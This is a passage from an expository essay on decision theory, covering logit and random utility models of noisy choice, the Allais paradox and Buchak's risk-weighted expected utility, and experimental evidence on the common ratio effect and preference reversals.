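Later researchers put the randomness into the theory. Suppose the coffee drinker picks whichever drink has the higher total, u(coffee) + ε₁ or u(tea) + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random errors. Let d = u(coffee) − u(tea). Then she chooses coffee whenever ε₂ < ε₁ + d.

Thurstone's normal curve would do for the errors, but a slightly lopsided one called the Gumbel distribution gives a much simpler answer. The chance that a Gumbel error is below t is

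P(ε < t) = exp(−e^(−t/s))

where s is the noise scale, which is larger when the errors are more spread out. Fix coffee's error at some value t, and write y for e^(−t/s). The chance that tea's error falls below t + d is then exp(−y × e^(−d/s)). It remains to average this over all the values that coffee's error could take. Measured in terms of y, that error has a density of e^(−y) for every y above zero, so

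P(coffee) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−y) × exp(−y × e^(−d/s)) dy = 1/(1 + e^(−d/s))

This is the logit rule. If coffee's utility is higher by 1, she chooses coffee 73% of the time when the noise scale is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 0.5. She nearly always chooses coffee when the noise is very small, and chooses almost at random when it is very large. Researchers often write β for 1/s and call it the inverse temperature, as *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) does in a model of people choosing between gambles. AI developers use the same formula to train models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better.

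The rule depends only on the ratio d/s. A utility difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1 also gives 88%, and a difference of 0.5 with a scale of 0.5 gives 73%. We can't tell from choices alone whether someone who picks coffee 88% of the time likes it more than someone who picks it 73% of the time, or is only more consistent. If we know the noise is the same for both people, the first person's utility difference is twice as large as the second's.

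That assumption can easily fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone describes three specimens, A, B and C, where the better specimens make more variable impressions. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often. But impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. So the step from B to C is 1.5 times as large as the step from A to B.

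The noise may also depend on how hard a person tries. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) assumes that a decision maker can distinguish between similar situations as finely as she likes, but that greater precision takes more effort. It proves that when all situations are equally likely beforehand and the advantage of one action grows steadily across them, her best policy also produces an S-shaped curve, if her choices vary at all. The curve can change with how the information is presented, so a clearer menu could raise the coffee drinker's 73% without changing how much she values coffee.

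### Red buses and blue buses

With more than two options, the logit rule gives each one a share proportional to e^(u/s). The odds of coffee against tea are then e^(d/s) to 1, whatever other options are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959, as an axiom, that adding or removing other options must not change the relative odds of two that remain.

In a standard counterexample to Luce's axiom, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The axiom requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, and the two buses are also equally likely, so she now drives only a third of the time. More plausibly, she would still drive half the time and divide her bus trips between the two colours.

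The logit rule goes wrong here because it assumes that errors are independent. If she feels like taking the red bus today, perhaps because parking is expensive, she feels like taking the blue one too. Thurstone's law allowed for this through the correlation r. The economist Daniel McFadden, who in the 1970s made the logit rule a standard tool for forecasting travel, later developed models in which similar options share part of their error.

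McFadden's work also changed the meaning of the random part. In a traffic forecast, it includes everything about the commuters that the data leave out, such as how far they live from the bus stop. Every commuter might know exactly what she wants, in which case the errors would reflect what the researcher doesn't know, and much of the "noise" would be the hidden context described earlier. A figure of 73% could then be the share of people who always drive.

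In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak considered what random utility implies if the errors can depend on one another in any way. For a finite set of options, such a model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. On each occasion the person draws a ranking and takes the highest-ranked option available. Adding an option therefore can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If coffee's share of choices rose when juice was added to the menu, that would refute every model of this kind.

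Even a perfect record of choices does not always reveal the distribution over rankings. Suppose a drinker always ranks coffee and tea above juice and water. She prefers coffee to tea on half of days, and juice to water on half of days. She might prefer juice on exactly the days she prefers coffee, or on exactly the days she prefers tea. Both patterns produce the same choice frequencies from every menu, because she chooses juice or water only when the menu has neither coffee nor tea. Her choices again reveal only the marginal distributions, not the joint distribution.

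### Randomness inside the utility function

For gambles, it matters where the random part goes. One approach adds an error to the expected utility of each lottery. The other makes the utility function itself random. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer set out this second approach in 2006 under the name random expected utility. Each time a person chooses, she draws a complete utility function for outcomes and then maximises expected utility exactly. The probability that she chooses a lottery is the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks it first.

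Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, explain why the two approaches differ. Suppose one lottery's expected utility is 1 higher than another's, and the noise scale is 1. A person whose choices depend on expected utility plus a random error then picks the better lottery 73% of the time. If each lottery is replaced with a one-in-four chance of playing it, and nothing otherwise, the independence axiom implies that her preference should not change. But the gap in expected utility shrinks to 0.25 while the errors stay the same size, so she picks the better lottery only 56% of the time. Under random expected utility, the rate would not change, because every utility function she might draw satisfies independence.

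Added errors also imply that she will sometimes choose a lottery that is worse in every respect, which random expected utility rules out. Gul and Pesendorfer's model therefore keeps the axioms while letting choices vary. It replaces the single utility function with a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements.

### What 73% might mean for advice

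Suppose the coffee drinker chose coffee 73% of the time, and a host wonders whether to stop asking and always bring her coffee. The logit rule fits her choices with a utility difference of 1 and a noise scale of 1, but the host can't decide from that fit alone.

The same formula and choices can support opposite advice, depending on what the random part represents. If it represents slips, coffee is always better for her by 1, and she loses that amount on the 27% of occasions when she picks tea. Always bringing coffee would raise her average utility by 0.27. If it represents real changes in what she wants at that moment, picking tea is not a mistake. The host should keep asking, because she then always gets the drink with the higher total utility. Under the logit model, this is worth log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31, more on average than coffee every time.

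The variation might also come from firm preferences that change with the time of day, as in the first coffee example, in which case the host should take the time into account.

Or she may be torn between two options and prefer leaving the result to chance over committing to either. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use a model in which someone has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the lowest certainty equivalent that any of them gives it. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 by her first utility function and $6 by her second, and another is worth $6 by the first and $10 by the second. Each lottery scores $6. A coin flip between them is worth more than $6 by both functions, so it scores higher than either lottery alone, and a host who always gave her the same lottery would make her worse off.

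### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva looked for this wish to randomise in an experiment with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, but in others the choice was hard. For example, one lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, while the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. The computer paid for only one round, picked at random, so nobody could gain by building a portfolio across rounds.

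In the first part, each question came up several times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. In a later part, the students were told that they would answer the same question three times in a row, and 71% still changed their answers at least once. Nearly all of these changes were on the hard questions.

Tastes that drift with mood or circumstances should not drift back and forth within a few seconds, and a student who misjudges a lottery should repeat the misjudgment when the same question immediately reappears. Only 23% of the students fitted that pattern, varying their answers across distant repetitions but never in a row. Another 61% varied their answers in both cases but never wavered over a plainly inferior lottery, which suggests that they varied them on purpose. Asked afterwards, 79% of those who had switched within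 a row said they had done it deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify. Another 12% said they had changed their minds, and nobody reported a mistake.

These conclusions assume that tastes don't change between consecutive questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a model in which utility changes with every click would also fit, but the response times are evidence against it. On hard questions, the students took a median of 7 seconds to give the first answer in a row of repeats and 2 seconds to give each later one. That is barely enough time to move the mouse, so they were probably not evaluating the lotteries again.

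A further test doesn't rely on that assumption. On one appearance of each question in the first part, students could pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. The expected utility of the coin toss lies halfway between those of the two lotteries, so it can't exceed that of the better lottery, and nobody who maximises expected utility would pay for it, however often her utility function changes. But 29% of the students paid at least once. This is the experiment's strongest evidence against random expected utility as a complete account, though it comes from a much smaller group than the 71%.

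The pattern also appears with larger stakes and in choices other than bets. When Agranov and Ortoleva put one hard question to 26 students at the California Institute of Technology for ten times the stakes, half of them switched. In another group, choosing between earlier and later payments, 34% switched, as did 42% of a group dividing money among themselves and two strangers.

Hedging may not explain all of this. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen find that people who randomise in one kind of task tend to do so in others, which fits a stable taste for randomising. But they also find that some people randomise when one option is plainly better and there is nothing to hedge. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, used an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures. Ordinary variability in choice accounted for most of the mixtures people chose, and a settled taste for mixtures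 accounted for only a small share. Choice frequencies might eventually help settle this, because models of deliberate randomisation, such as the one in *Deliberately Stochastic*, allow an added option to make an existing one more popular, which no random utility model allows.

### Is the choice distribution the preference?

In an online discussion about inferring what people value, one commenter proposed that a preference is a probability distribution over expected choices, such as "70 percent to take coffee and 30 percent to take tea at breakfast". The other participant, who wanted to work out human preferences to give an AI a goal, disagreed. This participant saw preferences as rankings of outcomes that we have to infer from behaviour, and argued that people's choices don't always match their preferences because people are partly irrational. The first commenter replied that this split exists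 only because we define preferences as the rational part and call the rest noise, and that we could equally say every human being is six feet tall, plus or minus some error.

The height comparison is a good objection to treating real differences as error. If the drinker wants coffee on some days and tea on others, calling one of these her true preference is like calling six feet everyone's true height. But if we measure one woman ten times and get slightly different results, we can reasonably say that she has a single height and the differences are measurement error. So we need an independent reason to treat a choice as an error rather than a real change in what she wants.

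Some choices can be judged by an obvious standard. A student who takes 98 tokens when 103 are available has made a mistake. A standard is harder to find for matters of taste. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone insists that the proportions in his law are not proportions of correct judgments, because nothing outside the judge settles which specimen is more excellent. The second participant answered that people largely agree about what counts as irrational. Most would accept, for example, that they choose less rationally when drunk. This agreement lets us discount some choices, but it helps little in judging those of a sober person who has tea on three mornings out of ten.

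Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list ways to deal with inconsistent choices besides calling them errors. We can say that the options differed between the two occasions, for example by counting coffee at different hours as different options. We can take every reversal as a sign of indifference, but then people would count as indifferent about almost everything. We can define preference by how often a person chooses one option over another, as Mosteller and Nogee did, or go further and write choice probabilities into the axioms, as Davidson and Marschak tried to do.

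The frequency definition is still in use. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider it natural to say that a person prefers A to B if she chooses A more than half the time. This works if her choices vary through random errors of the logit kind, since the option with the higher utility always wins more often. It can fail if they vary with context. Suppose another drinker has three firm rankings:

- in the morning, coffee, then tea, then juice
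- in the afternoon, tea, then juice, then coffee
- in the evening, juice, then coffee, then tea

If we pool her choices equally across the day, she picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each two thirds of the time. Under the frequency definition, her preferences form a cycle that no utility function can represent, even though they are consistent at every hour of the day.

Choice frequencies are also a poor measure of how much a choice matters. Davidson and Marschak wanted a larger utility gap to produce a higher choice probability, but saw that this fails when people are certain. Almost anybody would choose 6 cents over 5 cents every time, and $5,000 over nothing every time. Both frequencies are 100%, so if we measured strength of preference by frequency, the extra cent would have to be worth as much as the $5,000.

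## From 1953: whether averaging utilities leaves out risk

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953 with two pairs of gambles. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but later writers usually use $1 million and $5 million.

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

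A person chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak says that most people choose A and D. They might choose A because it guarantees $1 million, and a chance of something larger doesn't make up for the risk of leaving with nothing. Between C and D, they might reason that they will probably win nothing either way, so they accept slightly lower odds for a much larger prize.

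No utility function allows both choices. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If a person prefers A to B, then

u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀

Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives

0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.1u₅ + 0.9u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀

Subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides gives

0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁

This contradicts the earlier result. The proof assumes nothing about how much people value money, so a utility curve that flattens faster doesn't help.

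### Allais's explanation

Allais did not think people who chose A and D had made a mistake. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person chooses, not how real people do. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), Allais said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule neglects "the probability distribution of psychological values around their mean", which he considered the fundamental psychological element of risk.

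A psychological value is a number for how much an outcome matters to somebody. Allais thought we could measure it without asking about gambles, for example by asking a person whether going from $1 million to $2 million would matter to her as much as going from $2 million to $5 million. Each outcome still has a single number. Allais objected only to ranking gambles by the average of those numbers, because a reasonable person may also care how widely the numbers are spread.

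This was the first full statement of the objection that averaging utilities leaves out something important about risk. The standard defence is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities already include a person's caution. But that defence requires a utility function that fits the person's choices, and no utility function fits the choices of someone who strictly prefers A and D.

Allais also ran a survey in 1952 of about a hundred people with good training in probability. He did not analyse the answers thoroughly until 1974–76, when he concluded that averaging utilities could not explain any participant's choices, whatever the utility function. He took their training as a reason to consider them rational. It is a good reason to think they understood the odds, but it does not show whether they should have obeyed the independence axiom, because that axiom is not part of probability theory.

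Allais wanted to add a term for riskiness to expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his theory, leaving aside an error term, as

value = EU + F(s, m/s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the gamble's utilities and m is their skewness, which measures whether the unusual results are mostly good or mostly bad. The simplest version ignores skewness and subtracts a fixed multiple of s. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. B then has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If we subtract 0.3 standard deviations, B scores 0.994, just below the 1 that A scores. D scores 0.020 and C scores 0.016, so this rule yields both of Allais's choices.

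However, the rule does so only if the multiple is between about 0.28 and 0.31. A worse problem is that it rejects some gambles that can't leave this person worse off. For example, a free ticket with a 1% chance of $1 million has a mean utility of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it scores about −0.02 and, under the rule, she should refuse it. Allais thought that a rational person would never refuse such a ticket, so he needed a subtler way to account for spread.

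### Weighting the chance of doing better

In rank-dependent theories, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the weight on an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes. Buchak turned this idea into a theory of rational choice called risk-weighted expected utility.

She motivates it with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Under expected utility theory, both must have a utility curve that flattens, even though only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

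The expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one, plus the possible gain multiplied by its probability:

EU = u(worse) + p × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a risk function that describes how much a chance of improvement counts for this person. It never falls as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. For more outcomes, we list them from the worst, x₁, to the best and add up the possible improvements:

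REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃ or better)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 1/2 chance of improvement gets a weight of only 1/4, so Bob would value the coin flip at $25.

Now take Allais's gambles, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p². B gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is

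0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901

C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Buchak's rule picks A and D, while expected utility with the same numbers picks B and D. They differ because Buchak's rule gives extra weight to certainty. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% increases r by 0.0199, while raising it from 10% to 11% increases r by only 0.0021. In expected utility theory, both steps count for 0.01. Any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 for $5 million gives the same choices as the value of 2 used here.

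Under this risk function, the person values a gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result. If one play has probability p of reaching a given utility, two independent plays both reach it with probability p². On average, the worse result equals the mean utility minus half the average gap between the two plays. For D, the mean is 0.2 and the average gap is 0.36, so the value is 0.02. The rule therefore penalises spread, as Allais wanted, but it never makes a free ticket worse than nothing. The ticket with a 1% chance of $1 million is still worth 0.0001.

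Buchak argues that the risk function measures how a person pursues her aims when she can't be sure of achieving them, which is neither a belief nor a desire. For example, she might prefer to secure a decent outcome or to keep open the chance of an excellent one. Expected utility theory assumes there is one correct way to make this trade-off. Buchak thinks rational people can make it differently, just as they can have different tastes.

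A person's choices can distinguish a flattening utility curve from a cautious risk function. In coin bets that pay more for heads than for tails, someone with r(p) = p² always gives heads a weight of ¼ and tails ¾. Within this group of bets she behaves like an expected utility maximiser, so we can measure her utilities in the usual way. When tails pays more, the weights swap, and this change reveals her risk function. Buchak's theorem generalises the argument. If a person's preferences satisfy its axioms, which include a weaker form of the sure-thing principle, they determine her probabilities, her risk function and, apart from its scale and zero point, her utility function.

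### Savage's lottery tickets

Savage admitted that he had preferred A and D himself when he first saw a version of the problem. He then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

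If the winning ticket is one of the last 89, the choice makes no difference in either pair. If it is one of the first 11, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Savage concluded that his preference for D was an error and switched to C.

The table shows that choosing A and D violates the sure-thing principle, but whether those choices are irrational depends on whether the last column should matter. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that it should not. Sugar can make coffee better because we have them together, but a person never receives the prizes for two different tickets, so one prize can't affect the value of another.

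Allais thought it could. In the first pair, only ticket 1 keeps her from having a guaranteed $1 million. In the second, she has no guarantee, whatever ticket 1 pays. A guarantee is a property of the whole row, so a person who compares the gambles one column at a time will miss it. Buchak calls such properties "global". Savage's argument fails if they are legitimate reasons for choosing, and that can't be ruled out from the table alone.

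Experiments can at least test whether people choose differently when they see the structure of the gambles. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalyse earlier experiments, including one that John Conlisk published in 1989. Of the 236 people in Conlisk's experiment who saw the standard gambles, 44% chose A and D, while 7% made the opposite violation by choosing B and C. Of another 212 people, who saw a version that broke the gambles into three steps, only 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C.

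This supports Savage, because it suggests many people choose A and D only when they don't see how the two pairs are related. But dividing a gamble into steps may also draw attention away from the guarantee, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many students still violated the principle after reading an argument for it.

### Changing plans halfway through

Other defences of independence consider what happens when a person learns part of the result before she finishes choosing. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² owns gamble B. She values A slightly more, so she pays a small fee to swap. The organiser then announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 11.

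If it is not, she gets $1 million, as she would have with B, but she has lost the fee. If it is, A gives her $1 million for certain, while B would give her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. By her rule that chance is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than 1, so she pays a second fee to swap back. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up with what B would have paid, minus at least one fee. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

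She can avoid it by refusing the first trade if she realises that she would later swap back. But then, because she can't rely on herself to keep A, she is left with B, a gamble she likes less. She would even pay somebody to withdraw the later offer.

She may also refuse free information. If she chooses now, she can have A, which is worth 1 to her. If she hears the announcement first, she knows she will gamble whenever the winning ticket is among the first 11, so her prospects are those of B, worth 0.9901. An expected utility maximiser never expects to lose by hearing free information before she chooses.

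Alternatively, she could choose A and stick to it whatever the organiser announces. Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice. Critics ask why she should follow an old plan when the other 89 tickets have been ruled out and she would now prefer to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who violates expected utility theory must either choose inconsistently over time or consider more than the consequences still possible. Mark Machina replied that ignoring the risks a person has already run is a form of independence, which somebody who values gambles as a whole has no reason to accept.

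Buchak accepts that a risk-averse person may turn down free information, but denies that this is irrational, since information can lead people into choices that turn out badly. In this example, the announcement might lead her to give up a certain $1 million and win nothing. Rachael Briggs answered in 2015 that people who violate the sure-thing principle can end up following a strategy that does worse than an available alternative in every possible state. The money pump is such a case, because keeping B would have left her richer whichever ticket won. The objection is strong against somebody who takes each offer as it comes, but weaker against somebody who plans ahead, because she avoids a sure loss of money, although she may have to give up A or keep to a plan she no longer likes.

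In 2017, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different objection. They argued that Buchak's theory applies to outcomes that include everything a person cares about, and that it may then fail to produce Allais's choices. For example, suppose the rest of her life has an even chance of adding 10 units of utility or nothing, independently of the lottery. With r(p) = p², A is now worth 3.50 and B is worth 3.54, so she chooses B. If we again imagine two plays, this larger risk turns out differently in them half the time and then determines which play is worse, so the spread of the lottery prizes counts only half as much.

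A more cautious risk function, r(p) = p⁵, restores both of Allais's choices in this example. But someone with that function would value an even chance of a utility of 1, taken alone, at only about 0.03. Buchak's defenders could also say that people should consider the lottery separately from the rest of their lives. A person's choice would then depend on where she draws the boundary between the two.

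### Adding regret to the outcome

Some defenders of expected utility theory agree that choosing both A and D can be rational, but say the table of prizes is incomplete. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $1 million may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed. If B's worst outcome is "nothing, with regret", the proof no longer works, because u₀ would have to stand for two different outcomes.

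We can calculate how strong the regret has to be by keeping the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and giving "nothing, with regret" a utility of −x. B's expected utility is then 1.09 − 0.01x, which is less than A's only if x is more than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as missing out on $1 million. But if $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, x only has to be more than 1. So regret is a plausible explanation for people who would gain little from the extra $4 million, but much less plausible for those who badly want it.

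As with the snack orders earlier, the theory can become empty if we redescribe outcomes however we like. Broome suggests treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. This restores some content, but we then have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and we can't do that from the axioms alone. If we decide that a person may reasonably care about having had a guarantee, we have allowed much of what Buchak wanted to allow.

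Redescription also creates more of the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires. If we describe A's real outcome as "$1 million, with the comfort of certainty", she must then have preferences about a gamble that gives her that comfort with a probability of 50%, but a gamble can't give anyone the comfort of certainty.

Regret also doesn't cover every reason for choosing A. Bob might want the guarantee even if he knew he would immediately forget the choice and never regret it. In Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson's version, which doesn't rely on feelings, the value of an outcome depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, so getting nothing is worse in itself when she could have had $1 million. Their theory still averages numbers, but those numbers now measure what happened against what could have happened.

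### Does the pattern survive when choices are noisy?

How often people choose A and D depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy and colleagues combined data from 83 experiments, with a total of 9,152 observations. The Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse, B and C, when the prizes were imaginary, but slightly less common than the reverse when they were real. In one laboratory study of students, 29% chose A and D for imaginary millions, but only 7% did so for small amounts of real money.

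Real prizes are usually small, so results from experiments that use them don't tell us what people would do with real millions. The Allais pattern was more common when the middle prize was close to the top one. The reverse pattern was more common when the riskier gamble split the probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, instead of 10 to 1 as Allais did.

Most recent work on noise concerns a simpler pattern, also from Allais's 1953 paper, called the common ratio effect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Independence implies that dividing both probabilities by four should not change anyone's preference, but when the experimenters did this, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

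Adding random errors to expected utility can produce part of this pattern, so in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 900 people online for valuations as well as choices.

The method compares the answers to two questions, such as "What certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $100?" and "What sum, with a 25% chance of winning it, is as good as a 20% chance of $100?" Expected utility theory implies the same answer to both, but a person who especially values certainty should name a smaller sum in the first case. The researchers found no systematic difference of this kind.

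Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that valuations can mislead too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money, and without noise she would answer $64 to both questions. If an error raises or lowers her evaluation by 1 unit of utility, her answer to the first question becomes $49 or $81, which averages $65. In the second question she has only a 25% chance of winning the sum, so the sum's utility must change by four times as much to offset the same error. Her answer becomes $16 or $144, which averages $80. She appears to value certainty even though she maximises expected utility and her errors are symmetric. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, when the chance of winning in the first question is above one half, any pair of positive average valuations can come from an expected utility maximiser with some degree of risk aversion and some symmetric noise. Counting how often one valuation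 exceeds the other avoids the problem here, but not if the errors in the two answers are correlated in certain ways.

They recommend going back to choices, with a stricter test. Under many models of noise, errors can bring a choice rate of 80% down towards 50%, but not below it. So they count a common ratio effect only when most people choose the safer option in the original pair and most choose the riskier one in the scaled-down pair. They applied this test to 143 existing designs with 14,909 participants, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) had collected in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* In 79% of the designs, a smaller share of people chose the safer option in the scaled-down pair than in the original. On the stricter test, 41% showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed its reverse.

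Expected utility maximisers can produce even a reversed majority if their errors are unusual. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs, and the rest prefer the riskier one in both. If the larger group never errs in the original pair but chooses at random in the scaled-down pair, the safer option's share falls from two thirds to one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test allowing for such errors can hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments with a decision maker who clearly violates expected utility theory. The permissive test detected the violation 3 times, and theirs detected it 9,727 times.

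In the choices from the 2024 experiment, however, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases under the stricter test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think this is because the experiment covered a wide range of prizes and probabilities. In another simulation, a decision maker who weights probabilities unevenly switched in only 383 of 3,645 combinations, and the options in those 383 all had similar average payouts. Earlier researchers had mostly studied such combinations, so their results show that the effect exists but not that it is widespread.

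Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, looked for violations within individuals. They had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times, and timed each decision. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can help separate preferences from errors. The researchers inferred that a student preferred one option only if, at every moment after the question appeared, she had chosen it by then at least as often as the other. When this holds, any model in a broad class that fits both her choices and her response times must give that option a higher utility.

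The method identified a preference in about 89% of cases. In the three tests of the common ratio effect, 9% to 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, compared with 52% to 65% after the researchers scaled down the probabilities. Allais's original pattern, the common consequence effect, was weaker. It appeared in two of three tests, where the share preferring the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%. These results are the best evidence that noise alone does not explain Allais's findings, because they don't depend on assuming a particular utility function or distribution of errors.

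McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, then tested how far the effects extend. They asked 2,102 people for valuations and choices across 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects close to the classic examples, but across much of the rest of the range the common ratio effect was modest and the common consequence effect was clearly reversed. People also liked mixtures. For example, a person might prefer $27 to a 90% chance of $35, but like a mixture of the two better than either: a 90% probability of getting the $27 and a 10% probability of getting the gamble on $35.

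Expected utility theory can't explain a taste for mixtures, and neither can Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². If a person with that risk function thought the $27 and the chance of $35 equally good, she would like the mixture less than either. If each is worth 1, the mixture is worth 0.982. McGranaghan and colleagues found that no leading alternative to expected utility explained the whole pattern, and even the most common combination of effects accounted for only 15% of individual observations. These results suggest that many people who violate independence are not following a rule like Buchak's, but they don't refute her theory, which she proposed as an account of what rationality permits.

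## From 1971: preferences that change with the question and the options

Expected utility theory and Buchak's alternative differ on how to rank gambles, but both assume that a person has one ranking, which any clear question about it will reveal. In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a reason to doubt this. The odds of a gamble mostly determined whether people chose it, while the size of its prize mostly determined the price they put on it. There should therefore be pairs of gambles where people choose one but put a higher price on the other.

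Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs such as the following:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The average payouts are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the riskier bet 88% of the time. They priced the riskier bet higher in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, but priced the safer bet higher in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier one.

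These students only imagined the bets. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the third. They still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer one, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal.

Random slips can't explain this pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and slips at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safer bet both times and d the share that favour the riskier bet both times. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

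p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the first experiment gives 0.295, so no combination of true preferences and slips fits that result exactly. A statistical test also rejected the model in every experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

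### Two economists try to make the effect disappear

David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical. Their paper *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed every explanation they could think of that would leave economic theory intact. For example, students might not think hard about imaginary bets, might ask too high a price out of a habit of bargaining, or might distrust experimenters who were psychologists.

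The two economists ran the sessions themselves and let students say they were indifferent. They paid one group for a single decision, drawn at random, so that earlier winnings could not affect later answers. Some students also gave the sum they found exactly as good as each bet, with no mention of selling. Students who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher in 56% of cases without real incentives and in 70% with them. The opposite reversal stayed below 15% in both groups.

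Grether and Plott wrote that, taken at face value, such data suggest that people don't optimise anything, even in the simplest choices. But the results don't require that conclusion. The students' errors were regular enough for Lichtenstein and Slovic to predict, and a person can pursue a goal with a method that works better for some questions than others.

### Why no single ranking fits both answers

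Call the safer bet S and the riskier bet R, and suppose that a person finds S exactly as good as s dollars and R exactly as good as r dollars. If she prices R higher and prefers more money to less, then

R ~ r dollars ≻ s dollars ~ S

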